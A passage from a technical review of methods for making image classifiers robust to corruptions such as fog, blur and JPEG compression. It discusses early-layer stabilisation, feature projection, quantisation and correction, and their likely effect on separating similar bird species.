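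To test whether stable channels make the network more robust, Yang and colleagues ranked the channels of the first stage by their average distortion and set the output of half of them to zero. They then trained a linear classifier on clean-image features at each of several depths and measured its robustness gap. The gap was smaller at every depth when they kept the stable half than when they kept the unstable half, for all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions.

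The experiment changes the network directly, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. But a smaller gap does not guarantee higher accuracy on corrupted images, as the earlier comparison of AlexNet with ResNet-50 showed.

The method in *Suppress and Diversify* builds on this result. In the first five epochs of training, it repeatedly passes a batch of clean images and their corrupted copies through the first-stage filters. It gives the current set of $K$ filters the score

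$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(z_k, \hat z_k) + \lambda\,\sigma(n/N).$$

Here $R$ measures how similar the clean and corrupted outputs are, $n$ is the current step, $N$ is the total number of steps, $\lambda$ is set to 1, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function. By default, $R$ is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of features arrange the same images.

The method stores the set of filters with the highest score so far. After the last step, it keeps the most stable half of the stored filters and replaces the other half with altered copies of the kept filters. It makes these copies by shuffling the filters' input channels and flipping or transposing their weights. It then freezes the first stage and trains the rest of the network as usual.

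Yang and colleagues describe the score as a balance between stability and discriminability, but its second term depends only on how far the schedule has advanced, not on how well the filters separate classes. Their reason is that networks develop more discriminative features as training goes on. For example, if $\sigma$ is the standard sigmoid function, filters with an average similarity of 0.95 at step 1 score 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.50. Filters with a similarity of 0.85 at step 5 score 0.85 + 0.73 = 1.58, so the method ranks them higher even if they separate the classes no better. It then uses similarity alone to choose which half of the filters to keep.

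The method raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7% but lowered its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. In a test with ResNet-18, most of the gain came from the altered copies. Selecting a stable set of filters raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 33.5%, and adding the copies raised it to 34.8%. Treating a random half of the filters the same way would show how much choosing stable ones matters.

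Yang and colleagues also varied the share of filters that ResNet-18 kept. The last column is the robustness gap calculated from their figures.

| Filters kept | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.2% | 32.9% | 36.3 |
| 50% | 69.1% | 34.3% | 34.8 |
| 40% | 68.6% | 35.4% | 33.2 |
| 30% | 68.4% | 35.3% | 33.1 |
| 15% | 66.0% | 34.6% | 31.4 |
| 10% | 62.4% | 31.1% | 31.3 |
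| 5% | 59.0% | 28.2% | 30.8 |

The network with the smallest gap was the least accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Its first stage has 64 filters, so keeping 5% leaves about three, and altered copies of three filters probably can't capture all the information the later layers use. A very strict preference for stability therefore reduces accuracy even on ImageNet, where many of the classes look different.

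When Yang and colleagues applied the method further into ResNet-18, the gain shrank and then became a loss, with accuracy on ImageNet-C falling to 30.6% at the deepest position they tried. The effect also depended on the type of corruption. In a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe, the method cut the corruption error from 67.5 to 57.0 for Gaussian noise and from 80.7 to 54.7 for pixelation, but raised it for snow, for brightness and, from 48.8 to 52.5, for fog.

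### Stability that fades during training

In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the same group studied how early layers change during training. They began with AugMix and Mixup, two popular ways of making networks more robust. AugMix trains on blends of several altered copies of each image, and Mixup trains on blends of two different images and their labels. In ResNet-50, both methods clearly reduced the robustness gap of linear probes on deep layers but hardly changed it for probes on early layers.

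Yang and colleagues concluded that early layers are a bottleneck for robustness. Another possible explanation is that AugMix and Mixup had little room to reduce the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy in those layers. Probes on the first layers of an ImageNet classifier are usually inaccurate, and a probe that is right on 10% of clean images can't lose more than 10 points on corrupted ones. Probe accuracy on the corrupted images would help decide between the two explanations.

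The next experiment compared ResNet-18's features for clean and corrupted images throughout training. In the early layers, the CKA similarity between them was highest near the start of training and then declined, more steeply for severe corruptions. The estimated mutual information between the clean and corrupted features also fell. Neither measure declined similarly in the deeper layers.

Yang and colleagues proposed two ways to preserve the early state. *Early-phase stabilization* freezes the early layers after a few epochs and keeps training the rest. *Asymmetric weight reversion* saves a copy of the early layers, trains the whole network for longer, and then restores the copy. After that, the early layers train at a very low learning rate while the later layers adapt to them.

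| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% |
| Early-phase stabilization | 42.5% |
| Suppress and Diversify | 42.7% |
| Asymmetric weight reversion | 43.1% |

The three methods improve accuracy by similar amounts, perhaps because they all stop or slow the training of early filters. The gains were smaller when the methods were added to AugMix. Early-phase stabilization then lowered the average corruption error over four versions of ImageNet from 73.4 to 72.9. Weight reversion lowered it to 72.4 but also lowered clean accuracy by 2 points.

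Yang and colleagues froze the early layers of ResNet-18 at different epochs, from 0 to 40. Robustness was always better than with ordinary training, and slightly better the earlier they froze the layers. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves the filters at their random starting values. The network may therefore start with its early stability rather than learn it, and lose some of it as the filters adapt to the training images. This reading differs from the study's title, which suggests that robustness emerges early in training.

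Learning to detect fine detail could cause that loss. A filter that starts to respond to thin stripes will also respond more to noise, which lowers its stability but may raise its discriminability for birds. Measuring the Fisher ratio for pairs of similar classes during training would test this.

### Where robust networks differ from ordinary ones

Evidence that early layers matter for robustness goes back several years. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, trained one copy of a network on clean images and other copies on corrupted ones, all from the same starting weights. Let $v_c$ be the change in the weights after training on corruption $c$, and $v_{\text{base}}$ the change after training on clean images. The *robust weight signature* is the part of $v_c$ that does not lie along $v_{\text{base}}$:

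$$\text{RWS}_c = v_c - P_{v_{\text{base}}}(v_c),$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the direction of $v_{\text{base}}$. Subtracting the projection is meant to leave only what the network learned about the corruption.

In VGG-16, the first five layers accounted for more than 65% of the signatures' total size, measured relative to each layer's ordinary weights. A large change in the weights could still have little effect on accuracy, so Cai and colleagues added the signatures to ordinary networks and tested them. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adding the signature to all layers raised average accuracy from 65.4% to 75.4%, while adding it to only the first five layers raised accuracy to 84.9%. For ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, both versions raised accuracy from 29.7% to about 53%. These results assume that the corruption in each image is already known, so that the matching signature can be used.

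Signatures also worked across datasets. A VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 scored 36.8% on corrupted images. Adding signatures from CIFAR-100 raised this to 58.6%, and signatures from CIFAR-10 raised it almost as much, to 55.7%. The useful change to the early layers seems to depend more on the corruption than on the classes. If that holds for birds, signatures learned from everyday objects might also help a bird classifier.

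In transformers, some of the improvement appears later in the network. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Despite the title, they used no adversarial attacks. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Fine-tuning on one corruption made almost no difference to accuracy on the other.

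Gao and colleagues then applied the network's final classifier to the output of every layer to find the first layer at which the right class got the highest score. After fine-tuning, that layer came earlier on average, especially for blur. But all the networks gave the right class about the same probability in the early layers, and those fine-tuned on the strongest corruption gave it a higher probability than the others only in the middle to late layers.

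This is compatible with the results on early layers in convolutional networks. The final classifier is fitted to the form of features that the last layer produces, so it can fail to detect class information that an early layer holds in a different form. A change in the first layers could also raise the correct class's score only after later layers have processed it. Training a separate probe on each layer would show where class information survives.

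### What this could mean for similar classes

A network trained on broad labels can still separate the finer classes within them, but it may fail to when those classes look alike. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained ResNet-18 on the pairs. A simple clustering method could still recover the original classes from the last layer, and a probe trained on the clusters reached 93% accuracy. With the natural groups of CIFAR-100, however, crabs overlapped with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles, while less similar classes in the same group stayed visibly apart.

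Earlier layers may keep more of these fine distinctions. In *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) froze a network trained on broad labels and trained a fine-grained classifier on the output of each layer. Information about the fine classes declined with depth, most sharply in the deepest layer, but classifiers trained on the intermediate layers still performed well. They therefore trained the final features to match the intermediate ones and to reconstruct the image. With one labelled example per class, accuracy on the fine classes of CIFAR-100 rose from 33.8% to 37.4%, although most of that gain came from the reconstruction.

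Intermediate layers might therefore be useful for telling similar classes apart in corrupted images. They keep distinctions that later layers lose when a network is trained on broad labels, and they are more stable than the deepest layers as measured by the distortion ratio. But Zhao and colleagues used only clean images, and training on species labels favors keeping the differences between species through the last layer.

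The findings about early layers are untested on similar classes. *Suppress and Diversify* and the study of training dynamics report results on versions of ImageNet, on object detection and on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. None of these is a fine-grained classification task. An appendix to *Suppress and Diversify* has a section on "fine-grained corruption robustness", but "fine-grained" there refers to a breakdown of results by type of corruption.

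Stabilizing early layers could make similar classes harder to separate. Yang and colleagues disturbed the middle and high spatial frequencies of images and found that their frozen or restored networks made fewer errors. Tests with shuffled image patches also suggested that these networks relied more on overall shape. Both changes help a network recognize a bird in a noisy photograph, but two terns can have the same shape and differ only in a small mark. If the stable filters blur that mark, later layers can't restore it.

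Researchers could check this without collecting new images, because 120 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. They could take networks trained with and without the early-layer methods, restrict each network's choice on ImageNet-C to ten breeds or to ten dissimilar classes, and compare how much the methods raise accuracy in each case. If the methods raise accuracy among dissimilar classes but not among breeds, the early layers have probably become more stable by losing fine detail. Researchers could also compute the Fisher ratio for pairs of breeds, with the filters that the selection keeps and with those it discards, to see whether the selection causes this loss.

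## Projecting or correcting features while keeping similar classes apart

Some methods try to undo a corruption inside the network by discarding the directions in which it moves the features, or by moving the features back towards their clean values. When classes are similar, those directions may also carry the small differences between the classes. A method can then make the features more stable but lower accuracy.

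### What each method can discard

*Feature projection* maps features onto a smaller set of directions or stored vectors that change little under corruption. In its linear form, we choose a few perpendicular directions of length 1, put them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and replace the feature vector $z$ with

$$Pz = UU^{\top}z.$$

Everything at right angles to the chosen directions disappears, whether it came from fog or from the mark on a tern's head.

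*Quantisation* replaces each feature vector with the nearest entry in a *codebook*, a list of stored vectors. Suppose a single feature averages 0.9 for one tern species, 1.1 for another and 3 for fire engines, and the codebook holds the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. A shift of 0.4 no longer affects a fire engine, because the nearest stored value is still 3. But the values for both terns become 1, so the classifier can't tell them apart even on clean images. Storing 0.9 and 1.1 instead of 1 would separate them, but a shift of just over 0.1 could then make the classifier mistake one species for the other.

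*Feature correction* uses a learned module to map the features of a corrupted image towards those of its clean original. Training usually minimises the squared difference between the two, so the best possible module outputs the average of all the clean features that could have produced the corrupted ones. If blur has erased the mark that separates two tern species, and one species makes up 90% of the training photographs, the corrected features will lie nine tenths of the way from the rarer species to the common one. The classifier will then probably label both as the common species.

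### When a projection helps

The same projection can help one pair of classes and harm another. Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that a corruption adds a random shift to the features, with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the first axis and 2 along the second, and that nothing else varies within a class. The classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. Projecting onto the first axis removes the second, which is noisier.

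| Difference between the class centres | Error with both axes | Error with the first axis only | Error with both axes rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), dissimilar classes | 13.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| (0.2, 1), similar classes | 39.8% | 42.1% | 37.4% |

The projection removes nearly all errors between dissimilar classes but adds a few between similar ones. It shortens the typical feature shift by about three quarters in both cases, so measuring the shift alone would not reveal the added errors.

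To see when a projection helps, let $d$ be the difference between two class centres and $S$ the covariance matrix of the corruption, which records its spread in every direction. A nearest-centre classifier uses only an image's position along the line through the two centres. The distance between the centres is $D = \|d\|$, and the spread of the corruption along that line is

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{d^{\top} S d}}{\|d\|}.$$

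The error is $\Phi(-D/2s)$, as in the earlier two-class model. A projection changes the distance to $D_P$ and the spread along the line between the projected centres to $s_P$. The error falls if $D_P/s_P$ is larger than $D/s$, which is the same as

$$\frac{s_P}{s} < \frac{D_P}{D}.$$

A projection therefore helps a pair only if it removes a larger share of the corruption than of the difference between the classes. It keeps 89% of the distance and 50% of the spread for the dissimilar pair, but only 20% of the distance and 25% of the spread for the similar pair.

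The last column of the table shows an alternative that keeps every axis. It divides each axis by the corruption's spread along it before finding the nearest centre, so the noisy axis has less influence. This lowers the error for both pairs, and no classifier can do better in this model. The method requires knowing how far the corruption spreads features in each direction, which may differ between fog and blur.

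A real classifier has to use one projection for all its classes. A set of 200 bird species forms 19,900 pairs, most of which are not close lookalikes. A projection chosen for its average effect across all pairs could improve overall accuracy while making the most similar pairs harder to separate.

### Ten foggy birds

In *Deep Degradation Prior for Low-quality Image Classification* (2020), Wang, Cao and colleagues proposed correcting features near the start of the network. They first compared clear and foggy versions of 10×10-pixel patches from ImageNet and CUB photographs, plotting in two dimensions their features at "conv2_2", the fourth of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers. Clear patches from both datasets formed one cluster, and foggy patches from both formed another.

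They concluded that fog shifts early features in much the same way whatever the photograph shows. The plot exaggerates the similarity between the datasets, because they kept only patches with similar structure. Their conclusion is still plausible, because edges and textures occur in every kind of photograph.

To train the correction module, Wang and colleagues passed a clear image and its foggy copy through the frozen layers up to conv2_2. From the foggy image and its features, the module computed a correction to add to those features. Training minimised the squared difference between the corrected features and the clear ones, and used no class labels. They then inserted the trained module between the frozen early and later layers.

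Wang and colleagues trained a separate module for each type of corruption. Trained on ten foggy bird photographs, the fog module raised VGG-16's accuracy on foggy ImageNet-C images from 37% to 55%. The motion blur module, trained on ten motion-blurred photographs, raised accuracy under motion blur from 24% to 38%. Using 1% of the CUB images instead of all 11,788 lowered accuracy by only about 5%.

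Ten photographs can be enough to train the module because it learns from small regions. The features at conv2_2 form a grid of 112 × 112 positions, so ten images provide about 125,000 examples, although neighbouring examples overlap. At this scale, the edge of a wing looks much like the edge of a roof, so a module that learns to restore the contrast of one can also restore the contrast of the other.

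The bird pictures served only as unlabelled training data, and all the reported accuracies are for ImageNet classes. The experiments did not test whether a classifier could name the bird species after correction, so this successful transfer doesn't prove that the module preserves the differences between species.

The training objective also gives small marks little weight. In a 224-pixel image, a mark 8 pixels wide covers about 16 of the 12,544 positions in the grid, or 0.13%, so the module could restore the rest of the bird and get the mark wrong with almost no increase in its average error. Fog is easier to correct because the mark remains faintly visible. If blur has erased the mark, a module that treats birds and roofs alike can only fill in a typical patch.

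### Corrections that need little or unpaired data

*Lightweight Adaptive Feature De-drifting for Compressed Image Classification* (Peng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar correction to JPEG compression. JPEG compresses each 8 × 8 pixel block of an image separately, so the feature shift varies across the image. Peng and colleagues found that blocks with more detail lose more high-frequency information and that their features shift further. This is a problem for similar classes, which differ in such detail.

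Their method first estimates the shift in each block from the strengths of its wave patterns, then uses this estimate to correct the features after ResNet-50's first layer. They trained it on 800 photographs unrelated to ImageNet. At the heaviest compression they tested, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 31.7% to 49.0%.

At the lightest compression, the method raised accuracy only from 66.2% to 67.1%. Ten methods that remove visible compression artefacts all lowered it, to between 61.7% and 64.8%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, which removes fine textures along with the artefacts. Nobody has run the same comparison on birds, where smoothing could do more damage.

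Both methods train on clear and corrupted copies of the same image, which are hard to obtain for real fog. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Visual Recognition in Real-world Degradations via Unsupervised Feature Enhancement Module*, avoided this requirement with what they call the Deep Channel Prior. It uses the correlations between channels. If $f_i(p)$ is channel $i$ at position $p$, these correlations form the matrix

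$$G_{ij} = \sum_p f_i(p)\,f_j(p).$$

A large entry in the correlation matrix means two filters tend to respond in the same places. Liu and colleagues took 100 clear, 100 dark and 100 hazy photographs and plotted both their VGG-16 features and their correlation matrices. The features of the three groups were mixed together, while the matrices formed a separate cluster for each group. However, the groups came from three different datasets, so some of the separation may reflect differences between the datasets rather than the weather or lighting.

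Training has two stages. In the first, one module changes degraded features until another network can't distinguish them from clear ones. Meanwhile, a reverse module learns to recover the degraded features, which is meant to preserve the content of the image. In the second stage, another module adjusts the features so that their channel correlations match those of clear images.

With 100 unpaired training images, the method raised VGG-16's accuracy from 17.5% to 43.6% in the heaviest ImageNet-C fog, but only from 8.3% to 15.3% under the strongest motion blur. This fits the earlier tern example, in which fog weakened the mark and blur erased it. On photographs of 20 broad classes in real haze, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points for VGG-16 and 9.4 for ResNet-50. Both networks still scored about 51% to 52%, compared with more than 93% on clear photographs.

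Unpaired training is riskier for similar classes because it never compares the corrected features of a tern with those of the same tern in clear weather. If haze has hidden the mark on its head, features with a dark mark and features with a pale one could both look natural, and the reverse module could turn either back into the hazy features. The correlation matrix adds up responses over all positions, so it doesn't record where on the bird a mark is. Liu and colleagues did not test any fine-grained classes.

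### Training the late features to match

We can retrain the network so that corruption changes its late features less, instead of adding a correction module to a frozen network. In *Self-Feature Distillation with Uncertainty Modeling for Degraded Image Recognition* (2022), Yang, Dong and colleagues started with a network trained on clean images and fed it clean and corrupted copies of each photograph. They trained it to classify both copies correctly and to bring the corrupted copy's final feature map closer to the clean copy's.

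Let $z$ be the clean features, $\hat z$ the corrupted ones, and $\theta$ an estimate of how hard it is to restore them at a given place in the feature map. The part of the training objective that compares features is

$$\frac{\|z - \hat z\|^2}{2\theta^2} + \log \theta^2.$$

A small extra branch of the network estimates $\theta$ and is used only during training. A larger $\theta$ reduces the penalty for a given error, so the formula puts less weight on regions that are hard to restore, although Yang and colleagues say it puts more. For a fixed error, the best value of $\theta^2$ is half the squared error, so a region with ten times the error gets a hundredth of the weight.

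Comparing features in this way does little to restore the hardest regions, which in the study's example maps are edges and textures. This could matter for similar classes, because those regions include marks like the one on a tern's head. Species labels could make up for it, because confusing two tern species would increase the training error.

ResNet-50's accuracy on the fifteen ImageNet-C corruption types rose from 39.2% to 63.4%. Most of the gain came from training on those same corruptions, since accuracy reached 58.4% without the feature comparison. On the four types left out of training, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 62.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.8% to 76.2%.

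### Keeping the original features beside the codebook

*Vector Quantization with Self-Attention for Quality-Independent Representation Learning* (2023), by Yang, Dong and colleagues from the same group, adds a codebook of 10,000 vectors to the end of ResNet-50. The network finds the codebook entry nearest to the feature vector at each position. It then places that entry beside the original vector, averages both over the image, and passes the result to a self-attention module, which learns to give some parts more weight than others.

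Training uses clean and corrupted images together. One part of the objective moves the codebook entries towards the features, another moves the features towards their chosen entries, and a third rewards correct labels. The group also tested simpler versions.

| Version of ResNet-50 trained on corrupted images | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| No codebook | 73.1% | 53.7 |
| Codebook entries replace the features | 74.3% | 50.1 |
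| Codebook entries added to the features | 74.7% | 48.9 |
| Codebook entries beside the features | 76.2% | 45.7 |
| The same with self-attention | 76.6% | 43.1 |

Even replacing the features entirely with codebook entries improved accuracy, so the codebook did not erase much that mattered for ImageNet's classes as a whole. But keeping the original features alongside the entries worked better, and Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing a single entry loses useful information. The classifier can still use the original features to make distinctions that the codebook has removed.

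The full method also increased the number of weights from 25 million to 58 million, so some of the improvement may come from the larger network. Giving the classifier a second copy of the original features in place of the codebook entries would help separate the effect of the codebook from that of network size. For similar classes, the most interesting comparison would be between full replacement and the side-by-side version. If codebook entries merge bird species, full replacement should do worse on birds than on broad classes.

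### Projecting late features

In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) projected the features that enter the network's last layer. They designed the method to defend against adversarial attacks and did not test it on common corruptions. It needs no further training and adds no computation when the network classifies an image.

The method computes the matrix $\Sigma$, the average of $zz^{\top}$ over the training images, and finds its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions $u_i$, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ equal to the average squared size of the features along it. If $w_c$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $c$, the method gives each direction the score

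$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(w_c \cdot u_i)^2.$$

It keeps the $K$ directions with the highest scores for each class, combines them into one set, and projects the last layer's weights onto that set. By default, $K$ is the number of classes.

The score measures how much a direction contributes to a class score on ordinary training images, but not how far fog or blur moves the features in that direction. The supporting theorem assumes only an upper limit, the same in every direction, on how far a change to the image can move the features. In the two-dimensional example, the score would not reflect that the corruption spreads features four times as far along one axis as along the other.

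The score can also be higher for axes that similar classes share than for those that separate them. Suppose that the first axis separates terns from other birds and has an eigenvalue of 4, and the second separates two tern species and has an eigenvalue of 0.2. The weight vectors for the two terns are (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5). For both species, the first axis scores 4 × 3² = 36 and the second 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05. If the method keeps only one axis per class, it keeps the first for both terns, and the part of their class scores that depends on the image becomes identical.

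Keeping more directions reduces the risk that a projection will merge similar classes. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the late-layer features of each class cluster tightly around the class average. The averages of 200 species span at most 200 directions, so a projection at a late layer can in principle keep every species apart. This isn't guaranteed at an earlier layer or in a network trained only on the label "bird".

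Projection improved accuracy under attack only slightly. For a ResNet-18 trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images, it raised accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 43.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 83.2%. For a normally trained network, it raised accuracy under the same attack from 1.0% to 4.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 88.5%.

Singh and colleagues also projected the second-to-last layer, reducing its 512 channels to 10. Accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 36.1%. This is some evidence that projection does more harm further from the output. But both layers are near the end of the network, and ten directions may be too few for features that have not yet clustered around their class averages.

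### Selecting concepts on corrupted birds

The removal of unstable concepts, described earlier, is the closest thing to a projection test on corrupted birds. Zhang and colleagues needed class labels only to retrain the last layer, not to find the unstable concepts. The table shows how much each classifier gained on birds.

| Classifier | Concepts kept | Corrupted CUB, all concepts | Corrupted CUB, selected concepts |
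|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 256 of 1,024 | 35.1% | 44.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 206 of 329 | 39.7% | 42.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 84 of 112 | 50.8% | 52.6% |

These figures are averages over ten corruptions at medium severity. Selecting stable concepts can clearly help with similar classes, at least on average. The new last layer probably matters too, because it can adjust its weights to the concepts that remain.

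However, a linear probe trained on all the CLIP features scored 59.1% on the same corrupted bird images, and was also more accurate than all three classifiers on clean ones. Describing the birds through concepts evidently lowered accuracy by more than removing the unstable concepts raised it. Anyone who can choose the classifier would do better to keep all the features.

The concepts that DCBM keeps come from crops of training photographs. On ImageNet, the most stable concepts were large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the least stable were thin, low-resolution slivers. In bird photographs, a small crop might show a bill or a head mark, so selection could favour the bird's overall shape over the details that separate close relatives. Average accuracy still rose, but it doesn't show what happened to the most similar species.

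### Early or late?

Late methods have produced the best results on ImageNet-C, as these figures for ResNet-50 show.

| Method | Features it changes | Clean images | Fifteen types | Four extra types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | None | 76.8% | 39.2% | 47.1% |
| Deep degradation prior | Early | 72.2% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| Self-feature distillation | Late | 76.2% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Vector quantisation with self-attention | Late | 76.6% | 65.6% | 60.2% |

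These methods differ in more than depth. The deep degradation prior leaves the classifier frozen and uses no labels, while the two late methods train with labels on the same fifteen corruption types. In a closer comparison, made while developing self-feature distillation, Yang and colleagues found that restoring shallow features gave 4.5% lower accuracy than restoring deep ones.

Peng and colleagues found the opposite for JPEG compression. At the lightest compression, accuracy was 67.1% when they corrected ResNet-50's features after the first activation function and 64.2% when they corrected them at the end of the first stage. Both positions are early, and both tests used a frozen network and a module trained on unrelated photographs. The results are compatible because early correction suits a frozen classifier when there are few suitable training images, while late correction works better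 when labelled images are available to retrain the network.

Corruptions shift features in simpler ways in early layers than in later ones, and a module can learn these shifts from almost any photographs. Early features are also more stable, as measured by the distortion ratio in *Suppress and Diversify*. But they separate classes poorly, so it is hard to know what a projection can safely remove.

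For example, an early filter that responds to dark patches will respond somewhere on almost every tern. Its average response may be nearly the same for two species, which would put its Fisher ratio close to zero. Later layers may still need that filter to detect whether the back of the head is dark. A projection that keeps only stable early directions, or only those that separate the classes on their own, could remove the filter's response, and later layers could not recover the lost information.

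This argument is an inference, because no published experiment appears to have projected both early and late features of a fine-grained classifier and tested it on common corruptions. Singh and colleagues compared two late layers under attack, and the comparisons of early and late correction used ImageNet's classes as a whole.

An experiment on projection could start with one network trained to classify bird species. At several depths, researchers would use clean and corrupted training images to find the directions in which the features shift most, then remove enough of those directions to halve the average squared shift. They would test the network with its later layers frozen and again after retraining those layers on clean images, since a frozen network might fail only because its later layers had never received projected features. As a control, they would remove the same number of random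 directions.

As in the earlier design, the test would have the classifier choose among either ten closely related species or ten random ones, and would compare groups with similar clean accuracy. If the argument is right, early projection should help with the random species but help less, or do harm, with the related ones. Late projection should affect the two kinds of group more equally. Repeating the test with a learned correction instead of projection at each depth would show whether the risk comes from changing features early or from discarding directions.

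The researchers could also test the condition derived above by measuring, at the last layer, how much of the class difference and how much of the corruption remain for each pair of species, then predicting which pairs will gain. At early layers, they would have to measure both after the later layers have processed the projected features, because distances between early features poorly predict the final decision. If the predictions fail even at the last layer, the two-dimensional example leaves out something important, such as corruptions that shift different species in different directions.
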